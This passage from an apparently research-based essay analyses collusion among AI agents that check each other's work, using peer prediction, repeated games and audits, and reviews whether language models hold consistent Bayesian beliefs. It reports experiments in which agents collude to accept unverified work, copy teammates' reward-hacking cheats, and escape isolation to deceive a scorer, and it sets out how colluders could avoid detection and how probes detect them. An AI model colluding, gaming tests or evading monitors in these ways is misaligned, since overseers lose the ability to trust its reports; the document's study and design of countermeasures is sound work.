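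1. The generator answers a batch of questions, and each discriminator labels every answer "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing the other labels.
2. The software computes a payment for each discriminator by comparing its labels with those of its peers.
3. An algorithm shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards labels that raise its payment, with a penalty for large changes. In the experiments, it did this ten times for batches of eight questions.
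4. The majority label becomes the group's verdict, and the generator earns a reward when its answer matches that verdict.

To compute the payment, the software splits the batch into two halves. For each half and each pair of discriminators, it counts how often both said "correct" (a), only the first did (b), only the second did (c), and neither did (d). It then calculates the determinant, ad − bc. The payment for the pair is the determinant from one half times the determinant from the other, and a discriminator's total is the sum over its peers. With four questions in each half, some possible results are:

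| Labels in each half | Determinant | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on two "correct" and two "incorrect" | 4 | 16 |
| The same, but one of them changes one label | 2 | 4 |
| One of them says "correct" every time | 0 | 0 |
| Each says the opposite of the other every time | −4 | 16 |

The determinant measures how much information the two sets of labels share. The standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, would work in principle, but *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of tasks gives an exact unbiased estimate of it. The determinant needs only twice as many tasks as there are possible labels, so four tasks are enough here.

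Kong, who devised this payment, proved that an agent maximises its expected payment by reporting honestly, whatever its peers do. The proof assumes that the questions look alike in advance and that each agent uses the same strategy for all of them. An agent that reversed every label would earn just as much, so the designer needs some other reason to think that agents use "correct" to mean correct. Even an honest report may be wrong, because it gives only the agent's own judgement.

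Chen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions, using models with about seven billion parameters. The table compares the majority verdict with the best alternative method they tried and with the best single discriminator before the updates.

| Questions | Best alternative method | Best single discriminator | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
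| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gains are real but hard to attribute to honesty. On ARC-Challenge, the two weaker discriminators rose from 57% and 60% to about 86%, while the strongest rose only from 83% to 85%. This looks more like weaker discriminators adopting a stronger one's judgements than like discriminators revealing what they already believed. On GPQA, the final score was still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

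The experiment also doesn't show that language models respond to payments, because Chen and colleagues extracted each model's probabilities once and then adjusted them with a separate algorithm, which left the model unchanged. They also assume that, because the models process each question separately, the discriminators' errors are independent. That is doubtful, since two of the three discriminators were based on Qwen models, and one of these was the same model as the generator.

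### Agreement that carries no information

Even with this payment, everyone approving everything is still an equilibrium. If an agent's peers always say "correct", every determinant is zero, so the agent earns nothing whatever it reports and has no reason to check the work. Kong's follow-up paper, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), defines truthfulness so that honesty must pay strictly more than uninformative reporting only when an agent believes its peers are honest.

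Chen and colleagues prove that their updates converge to a truthful equilibrium, assuming that agents stay close to truthful strategies throughout. In their own sample of eight questions, the agents did not reach that equilibrium. After the updates, two of the three discriminators said "correct" to all eight answers, which makes every payment zero. The majority therefore approved every answer and was right six times, compared with five before the updates. On a question about Jupiter's moon Europa, two discriminators had correctly rejected the generator's answer, but all three approved it afterward. One batch can't show how common this outcome is.

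Agents may remain in uninformative agreement even though they would receive higher payments if all were honest. No agent can raise its payment by abandoning that agreement alone, and checking takes effort. Kong notes that no such mechanism can encourage effort from one agent when the others make none.

Agents can also earn a lot by agreeing on something irrelevant. Kong mentions participants who answer according to the first letter of the question without reading the rest. Suppose two agents approve an answer exactly when its question begins with a letter from A to M, and half the questions do. They would always agree and give both labels equally often. With a 0.9 prior, they would earn about 19 times as much on average as two accurate agents who report honestly. Agents could settle on such a rule deliberately, but a shared bias towards long answers might have a similar effect without any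 coordination.

A designer who can verify some answers could add the verified labels as another peer. An agent whose other peers approved everything would then earn strictly more by reporting its judgement. But the verified labels would need about twelve times the weight of an accurate agent's partner to make that agent abandon the first-letter rule.

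## Collusion that satisfies both conditions

Two checkers might both approve answers based on the first letter because they agreed to, or because training gave them the same odd habit. Only the agreement would be collusion, because collusion requires coordination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves communication or written agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other without talking. Both kinds count here, because each agent acts on what it expects the others to do.

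Other kinds of behaviour can produce the same verdicts. Suppose two checkers both approve a flawed patch:

| Case | Why the second checker approves | What would change its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Useful cooperation | The first checker shared a convincing test result | Better evidence about the patch |
| Correlated error | Both checkers misread the code in the same way | Using a different model |
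| Imitation | It saw the first checker approve | Hiding the first verdict |
| Collusion | It expects the first checker to approve its own work in return | Removing the chance of a return favour |

Agents that share an aim, such as getting a product released, may collude without needing a favour in return, which makes their collusion hard to tell from correlated error. Copies of a model can also act the same way at the same time without benefiting from it. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

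*Colosseum* (2026) therefore audits groups using both a judge's score for how collusive the agents' behaviour looks and their regret, which measures how far the outcome falls short of the best one available. A group can score high on either measure and low on the other, for instance when its agents plot but do no damage.

### Changing strategy alone or together

Two agents with a profitable agreement satisfy sequential rationality if neither gains by breaking it alone. Belief consistency doesn't rule out the agreement either, since colluders can have accurate beliefs about each other.

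The overseer's beliefs can be accurate too. Suppose one in five pairs of checkers passes everything and the other pairs are honest. This is the same mix as in the earlier game between a checker and an overseer, so the overseer's best choice is again to accept approved work. It can't do better without finding out which pairs collude.

An overseer would eventually suspect a pair that never rejected anything. If 30% of work is flawed, ten approvals in a row lower the overseer's belief that a pair is honest from 80% to 10%. To avoid detection, colluders therefore have to reject some work, such as work by agents outside the deal.

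### A deal between two checkers

Suppose two checkers review each other's work every round. As long as each passes the other's flawed work, both gain 1 per round. Either could instead report the other's work and gain 3 once, but from then on both would report everything and neither would gain anything from the other.

If there were only one round, both would report, because 3 is more than 1. The deal would also fail if both knew which round was the last. They would report in that round whatever had happened before, so they would have nothing to lose by reporting in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

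With no known last round, the outcome depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It includes the chance that the next round takes place at all. For a language-model agent, it probably depends less on impatience than on whether the agent will meet the same peer again and remember their last meeting. Colluding forever is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

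This is at least 3 if δ is at least 2/3. It is then a PBE for both checkers to pass everything until one of them reports, and to report everything afterwards. Neither gains by reporting first. After a report, each expects its peer to report its work, so it gains nothing by passing the peer's. Honest reporting from the start is also a PBE, at any discount factor, so there is again both a good PBE and a bad one.

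Now suppose there is a 10% chance per round of an independent audit, which costs each colluder 4 and ends the deal. The value V of colluding satisfies

V = 1 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × δ × V

so V = 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9δ), which is at least 3 only if δ is at least about 0.89. This assumes that a checker that reports its peer escapes the audit's penalty. The parts of the audit contribute as follows:

| Audit, with a 10% chance per round | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
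|---|---|
| No audit | 0.67 |
| Ends the deal but costs nothing | 0.74 |
| Costs 4 but lets the deal continue | 0.80 |
| Costs 4 and ends the deal, but a checker that reports still risks the cost | 0.85 |
| Costs 4 and ends the deal, and a checker that reports is exempt | 0.89 |

If the chance of an audit is above one in seven, collusion fails however much the checkers value the future.

### How trust enforces the deal

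Each checker in this game knows the other's strategy. In practice, a checker can't be sure that its peer will return a favour and not report it, so the deal depends on its belief about the peer's type. If a willing partner is worth W and an honest one costs the agent L by reporting it, the agent should make the first move only if the probability that the peer is willing is at least

L ÷ (W + L)

This formula comes from *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026). Suppose L is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Without audits, W is 10, and an agent should offer a deal if it thinks the peer is at least 23% likely to be willing. With the 10% audits, W falls to 3.2 and the threshold rises to 49%.

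An agent that makes a report reveals its type. Its peers then assign a high probability to its being honest, so they stop offering it deals. If they share this belief with others, the agent loses future partners as well as its current one. A collusive group thus uses beliefs about reliability to decide whom to exclude, just as an honest group uses them to decide whom to listen to.

Xing and Brian modelled academics who meet online and agree to give each other's conference papers inflated reviews. For a single conference, they proved that such deals should never form, however valuable publication is. Once a deal is made, writing the inflated review takes effort and risks punishment, while the reviewer's benefit depends entirely on what the partner writes. The deals can survive because authors see the reviews of their own papers, conferences recur every few months, and the online group remembers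 who kept their word.

Collusion is also easier to sustain when reviews take less effort to write. In a simulation of 20,000 reviewers, 68% could sustain a deal if they wrote the reviews by hand and 92% if they had machine help. Agents that can write a convincing false report with almost no effort would face even less of an obstacle.

### Equilibria that groups would not abandon

Economists have long studied collusion between inspectors and the people they inspect. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an engineer who samples a worker's output and reports faults to the owner. If the owner can monitor all payments, a fixed wage leaves the engineer with no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the reports. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do better by hiding faults and sharing the gain. The owner in this example has no other information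 about quality, so the reports become worthless. When language-model agents check one another, the secret reward could be a favourable verdict in a later check.

An overseer could instead compare several agents' reports, as peer prediction does. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) points out that the standard theory of such schemes assumes either that agents can't enforce agreements with each other or that the designer can prevent these agreements at no cost. Without collusion, a designer can learn correlated private information at no cost by making each agent's payment depend on the other's report. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) shows that this generally fails once agents can make side deals.

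They also prove that a designer loses nothing by considering only schemes that leave agents no reason to make a side deal. They assume that agents can enforce any side deal, as a stand-in for repeated interaction, so their model gives an upper limit on what colluders could achieve. Even then, each colluder has private information, so the deal must give each a reason to be truthful with the other.

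Other economists built resistance to joint deviations into the equilibrium concept. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, requires that no group of players could all gain by changing their strategies together. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed in 1987, considers only joint changes that members of the group would not then abandon. If the two checkers meet only once, honest reporting is not a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by agreeing to pass each other's work, but it is coalition-proof, because each would then break that agreement and report. If they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so they have reason to abandon honest reporting together even though it is an equilibrium.

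The deal is vulnerable to the same reasoning, because both checkers would gain by forgiving each other and starting again after a report. If they expect to do that immediately, reporting has no lasting penalty and the deal fails from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would have to refuse to cooperate for at least three rounds to make reporting unprofitable.

A designer who targets PBE would therefore also have to require that checkers cannot profit from any joint change they could sustain. In the example, auditing more than one round in seven meets this requirement.

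### Collusion and imitation in experiments

Anthropic tested three to eight agents in a pricing game. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

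Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the evidence is stronger for the private channel, where the agents wrote down their agreement. Identical prices can also result from sellers competing down to cost, and Anthropic gives neither the price levels nor the number of runs. The agents' similarity may also have contributed. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models how two sellers can collude more easily when both rely on the same pre-trained model.

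In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that verify each other's work, a setup closer to the game above. The rules allowed an agent to accept its peer's work only on the basis of a complete log, but the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and messages could hold only 200. Agents earned points for verdicts that matched the truth, and the correct verdict was usually to accept. Many pairs came to accept each other's work without the logs. Cahyono saved 45 histories from such pairs, 15 for each of three models, and resumed them under different conditions.

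When Cahyono told the agents that rewards had ended, both still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6 Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents that were responding to the reward should have stopped. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case, so it looks more like a precedent that the agents kept following than an equilibrium. An agent could gain from accepting without a return favour, because the points depended on whether a verdict was right. In nine of the 45 histories, however, the agents had explicitly agreed to relax the rule.

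*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a borderline case. Coding agents received problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and could read a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

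This is imitation rather than collusion, because the agents didn't need each other's cooperation and none gained from being copied. But the result for an overseer is much the same, because most of a team submits forbidden work and the rest are more likely to join in after seeing the record. Part of the copying could be rational for an agent that only wants acceptance, since the label shows that the cheat works. But most agents also copied a cheat marked "rejected", so that can't be the whole explanation. Vaid suggests that the record may also have given them a method they would not otherwise have used.

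Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

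### Remedies and their effect on shared evidence

Independent audits leave agents free to exchange evidence, but they can discourage honest cooperation because a checker that passes flawed work by mistake may look just like a colluder. If it faces the same penalty, it can protect itself by rejecting anything doubtful or refusing to rely on peers, which Idowu and colleagues call over-deterrence. Auditors also need to test whether a check took place at all, because a supervisor can collude by agreeing not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this kind of agreement from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found.

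Language models may respond to audits less predictably than the players in the repeated game. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. When Cahyono's agents received a ten-point penalty and a message naming their violation, mutual acceptance fell from 83% to 19% with GPT-6 Luna, but only from 100% to 82% with DeepSeek and to 86% with Gemini.

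Rotation works by lowering the discount factor. If it is 0.95 for a pair that stays together, a 30% chance of separation each round reduces it to 0.665, just under the two-thirds threshold. Tirole argues that the risk of collusion explains why organisations hire outside consultants and use mobile corps of civil servants. Random assignment also makes it harder to check whether promises were kept. In Xing and Brian's model, a reviewer whose partner doesn't end up with their paper can't tell whether the partner broke the deal or was unlucky.

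But rotation has little effect if the whole group remembers who reported whom. It may also spread collusion. Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a fresh copy while the reward continued, and within five episodes collusion returned in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6 Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Rotation also deprives honest agents of the track records they need to weigh each other's evidence. An overseer could keep those records centrally, base them on verified outcomes, and show each agent its current peer's score without naming the peer.

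Limiting private channels harms honest groups more than the other remedies do. It can prevent explicit agreements, but Anthropic's sellers matched prices without a channel. It also makes it harder to share evidence, and the groups in the hidden-profile experiments already failed because agents kept decisive facts to themselves. Letting the overseer read the messages preserves the exchange of evidence. Hiding the source of a report would make retaliation harder, at least in groups large enough that the reported agent can't guess who reported it, but it would also stop peers from judging how reliable the source is.

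Using different models should make each one's evidence more useful to the others, provided the added models are accurate, because their errors overlap less. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, because misbehaviour in one copy may mean that other copies will misbehave too. Model diversity protects less well against collusion that has already formed. When Cahyono's replacement agent was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

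An overseer with access to the models' internal activity can look for collusion without restricting what agents say. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trains a probe, a simple classifier, to separate the activity of colluding agents from that of honest ones. It then scores each agent, combines the scores across the group and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In one test, two agents in a blackjack game invented a code and passed information through ordinary table talk. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, the best probe for each of four model families reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. (AUROC is the probability that a random colluding case scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance.) Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for suspicious behaviour in the table talk, flagged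 every game, including the honest ones.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a serious weakness in this kind of evidence. In earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it, the published type of probe could not tell them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained to recognise refusers reached an AUROC of 1.00, but removing the instruction from the agents' input lowered this to 0.61.

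The decision itself left some trace. A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude reached an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one group in a hundred colluded, fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct. Probes did much better, with an AUROC of 0.995, on agents whose collusive goal came from training rather than an instruction.

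Giving the agents more room to communicate was the remedy that worked best in Cahyono's experiments. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs would fit, and planted faulty work. Agents from colluding pairs accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents whose memories had been wiped never accepted it. The colluding agents had started accepting unverified work when they had no way to check it, and they stopped once they could. Cahyono had built the cause of the collusion into the game, but the designer of a real system would first have to find it.

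## Whether elicited beliefs can be consistent

Every equilibrium described so far gives each agent definite probabilities. An overseer who sees an approval believes the work is 92.1% likely to be sound, and a colluding checker assigns a probability to its peer returning a favour. With language-model agents, someone has to decide what to measure as an agent's belief, because researchers use "belief" for four different quantities.

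### Four numbers that researchers call a belief

Suppose the overseer in the game with honest and approval-seeking checkers is also a language model. The table shows what belief consistency requires of each kind of belief after an approval.

| Belief | Where the number comes from | What consistency requires after an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited | The model's answer when someone asks | The answer is 0.921, whatever the wording of the question |
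| Decoded | A probe that reads the model's internal activity | The probe returns 0.921, and the model acts on that information |
| Implied | The model's choices, given its payoffs | The choices are the best ones for a belief of 0.921 |
| Computed | A separate program that applies a rule to the reports | The rule is Bayes' rule, and its inputs match the checkers' strategies |

Choices alone are weak evidence of an overseer's exact belief. Accepting the work is best for any belief above 0.733, so an overseer that accepts could hold a belief of 0.75 or 0.99. Varying the payoffs would narrow the range, but only if the model acts on the payoffs stated in the prompt.

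*BASIL* (2025), which studies how models' probabilities shift under pressure to agree with a user, counts only elicited probabilities as beliefs and assumes nothing about the model's internal states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected elicited and decoded beliefs separately while a model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze. Although the prompt showed the whole maze at every step, a probe could identify the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time just before the model started reasoning and only 13.1% of the time just after. The model had probably not lost track of its position, because its moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning, so a decoded belief depends on when and where the researcher probes the model.

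### The case against elicited beliefs

Some of the doubt about elicited beliefs is conceptual. PBE assumes that each player has a complete strategy and a belief at every information set, but a language model has no written-out strategy, only weights that turn text into probabilities for the next word. It also keeps no record of how far it trusts each peer, unless someone gives it a memory for that purpose, so it produces a number on the spot when asked. On this view, the model has no standing beliefs for Bayes' rule to constrain.

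The point about strategies is weaker than it looks. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, defines an agent's strategy as a function from every possible history to probabilities over its actions. A model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings is such a function, even though nobody has listed the function's outputs. PBE also doesn't require the model to store beliefs, since a designer could get a belief at each information set by asking the model a fixed question there.

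Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 90% or at least 95% with critics. A film can't be more likely to reach 95% than to reach 90%. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers broke rules like this one in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked in a single chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but their separate answers didn't come from one stable set of probabilities.

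Wording seems to matter less for stronger models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis using two wordings, one of which mentioned a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Changing the wording moved the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the same question again, but it moved Llama 4 Scout's answers much more.

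Even a stable answer may not be the belief behind a model's choices. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in half of them. If 45% of the patients it diagnosed have the disease and only 15% of the others do, its choices contain information missing from its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues looked for this pattern in four medical tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama, and found it in all 16 combinations. The missing information usually made only a small difference. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability cut the error in predicting the disease by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

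Running this test doesn't require knowing the model's payoffs, but passing it would not prove that a stated probability is sincere. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

The conceptual objection therefore doesn't rule out elicited beliefs, but the designer must specify the model, the prompt, the settings and the question. Consistency is then well defined for that combination, though someone still has to find out what the peers' strategies are.

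### Estimating a strategy by sampling

If a peer's strategy is a function, a designer can estimate it by running the peer's model many times. This works well for common behaviour. For example, a thousand runs on flawed patches would estimate the rate at which a checker approves them to within about three percentage points. The designer can then use that rate in Bayes' rule as the probability of an approval when the patch is flawed.

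Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. Suppose a checker that nearly always approves rejects one in 10,000 sound patches and ten in 10,000 flawed ones. As in the earlier example of accidental rejections, a rejected patch is then sound with probability 0.19. A designer who tests the checker on 1,000 sound patches and 1,000 flawed ones has about a one in three chance of seeing no rejections. Measuring the rejection rate for sound patches to within about 10% would take a million runs.

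Language models have an advantage over the players in a textbook game. They normally pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, which are never exactly zero, so in principle no verdict is off-path. If the verdict is a single word and the designer can see its probability, the designer doesn't need a million runs to estimate it. But a model that reasons first can reach the same verdict through countless different texts, and the designer would have to average over them. And if the temperature is set to zero, a model always picks the most probable word, so every other verdict becomes off-path.

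Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested models on small games and handled off-path events in two ways. They opened some hands with scripted moves that led to situations an equilibrium player would almost never reach, then watched what the model did. This can test whether an agent acts well after a surprise, but not what the agent should infer from it, because that depends on how often each type of player would have caused the surprise. To work out that inference, they assumed that the reference player makes every possible move with some small, equal probability. In the checker example, this assumption would put the belief after a rejection at 0.7, whereas the checker's real slips imply 0.19.

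An estimate also applies only to the prompt and settings that produced it. Kingston and colleagues measured how often models made the same move regardless of the state of the game. In a three-card version of poker, OLMo 2 13B did so in at most 37% of decisions with an earlier prompt and in all of them with a later one. Mistral Nemo did so less often with the later prompt. A peer whose owner keeps its prompt secret is therefore hard to sample even if its model is public, and a designer would most want to see the prompt of a checker that seeks approval.

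Kang avoids off-path events by aiming for Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than PBE. The proof covers agents that meet repeatedly and see each other's past actions. Each agent updates its beliefs about the others' strategies, samples one possibility from those beliefs, and plays a best response to it. If the agents' priors give some weight to the others' actual strategies, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Earlier work had shown that agents generally can't both learn each other's strategies and respond optimally in every situation that might have arisen, so Kang requires both only along the path that play actually takes.

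A guarantee about the actual path of play is not enough for an overseer worried about collusion. Two colluding checkers keep their deal because of what each expects to happen after a report. No report occurs while the deal holds, so the guarantee doesn't cover those expectations.

### Four tests of coherence

A researcher who doesn't know the peers' strategies can still test whether an agent's probabilities fit together. Here are four such tests, with an example of each:

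| Test | Situation | Coherent answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities sum to one | A patch either works or doesn't | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Order doesn't matter | From 0.5, a peer with 80% accuracy approves and one with 70% accuracy objects | 0.63 in either order | 0.63 in one order, 0.55 in the other |
| Updates match the evidence | Approval is four times as likely if the patch works | 0.5 rises to 0.8, and 0.2 rises to 0.5 | Both rise by 0.1 |
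| The average posterior equals the prior | From 0.7, a peer with 90% accuracy reports | 0.95 after approval, 0.21 after objection | 0.97 after approval, 0.40 after objection |

An agent that fails the first test can be made to lose money. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patch works and 40 cents for one worth $1 if the patch doesn't work. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and return exactly $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

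The test of order applies when the reports are independent given the truth. If the second peer saw the first one's report, the order is itself evidence, as in an information cascade.

For the third test, it helps to write probabilities as odds. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more likely it is if the patch works than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then becomes

log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(likelihood ratio)

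*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) defines a score called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between the updates a model makes and the updates Bayes' theorem prescribes. A model whose updates were all half the right size would still get a perfect score of 1, so the size of the updates needs a separate check.

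The last test is the martingale property, which means that an agent can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. In the table, the peer approves with probability 0.66, so the coherent agent's average posterior is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70, the same as its prior. The incoherent agent's average is 0.78, but if it expects to end up at 0.78, it should already believe 0.78. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses violations of this property to measure belief entrenchment, where a model's prior belief predicts which way that belief will move as it reasons. Drift in practice is only a warning sign, because an agent that follows Bayes' rule can also drift predictably on real evidence if its prior is inaccurate.

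A model's beliefs can violate the martingale property even when no new evidence arrives. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 paper, has a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and tracks the exact probabilities of its answers. The probabilities drifted in the early rounds, which violates the property. A checker that rereads its own earlier verdicts might drift similarly.

Passing these tests is not enough for belief consistency. An agent that never changes its mind passes all but the third, and one that misunderstands its peers can pass all four. In the pneumonia review, for example, an agent that mistakes a repeated objection for an independent one will lower a belief it should leave unchanged, yet its probabilities will still be coherent.

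*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tests coherence by comparing a model's stated posteriors with those implied by its own stated priors and likelihoods. Testing belief consistency instead requires the likelihoods that follow from the other players' real strategies, which researchers can calculate in games such as poker.

### Stated beliefs in poker and other games

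A poker player can estimate an opponent's hand from the remaining cards alone, or from both those cards and the opponent's bets. Only the second estimate could satisfy belief consistency. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, presented at ICLR 2026, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 beliefs elicited from Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, with both estimates. The beliefs were slightly closer to the estimate that ignored betting.

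The model's beliefs were also far from correct in other ways. It gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct probability was 66%. Its updates in response to the opponent's bets were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence those bets provided, with a correlation of about 0.06.

Kingston and colleagues found a similar weakness in three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which played five small games. At each decision, a separate prompt told the model to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, set out the steps of the update and asked for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding. Kingston and colleagues then calculated the correct beliefs for an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. They measured the error by how much probability a model had put in the wrong place:

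½ × Σ |stated probability − correct probability|

On average, the models misplaced 25% to 29% of their probability. Spreading it evenly over all possibilities would have misplaced 34% to 35%, so the models had some information. But an agent that kept its prior and never updated would have misplaced only 17% to 23%. Giving the models a record of earlier hands made their beliefs worse. The reference is one of many possible equilibria, which could account for part of the error. None of the three models tested was a reasoning model.

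### Beliefs read from internal activity

A model might encode more information about its opponent than its stated beliefs contain. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect this of a model trained to predict records of poker games. The best prediction of the next move is an average over the hands a player might hold, weighted by each hand's probability, so training rewards the model for tracking those probabilities internally.

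Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such beliefs in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-player games, an extended version of three-card poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player tries to hide that it doesn't know a secret word. For each game, Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to predict hidden facts from the model's activity just before it acted, and asked the model about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons.

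This doesn't quite show that the models held better beliefs than they stated. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on the right answers from hundreds of games, while the models had to answer without that help. Yamin and colleagues point out that such labels bring in outside information, which makes it hard to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief. The exception fits this concern. The stated beliefs were more accurate for the secret word, where an ordinary probe would not work, so Sobotka and colleagues instead compared the model's activity with its internal representations of the candidate words.

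Their results on updating are closer to a test of belief consistency, because in the repeated games they knew the strategy of each type of opponent. Early on, decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient then fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in the other two games. The models increasingly underreacted to new evidence, so a checker that works with the same peer for a long time would be slow to notice a change.

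Sobotka and colleagues also varied how much the models had to infer. When the prompt stated how each of two types of opponent would play, probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When the strategies also depended on the kind of round, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to work out the equilibrium strategy before comparing it with the opponent's moves, accuracy was no better and sometimes close to chance. PBE requires this last kind of inference, because a peer's aims determine its strategy and the strategy determines what its reports mean.

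### Reasoning, tools and training

Most of these failures come from models that answered without much written reasoning, and reasoning makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. After several experiments, all five models tested without reasoning gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, newer models calculated almost exactly the right posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout.

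In a harder version, no formula gave the answer, and simulation was the best approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but, without tools, sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. Stronger models have appeared since, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the main obstacle for current reasoning models.

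In the protein task, the prompt stated how often each class produced each result. An agent judging a peer is not given the corresponding likelihoods, so it has to infer how often each type of peer sends each message.

Training can teach a model to infer some hidden characteristics from choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies models that, over five rounds, recommend one of three flights to a user and then see which one the user wanted. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the user's true choices, and another learned from a Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The second version matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time and the first 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither did significantly worse when the evidence arrived in a different order.

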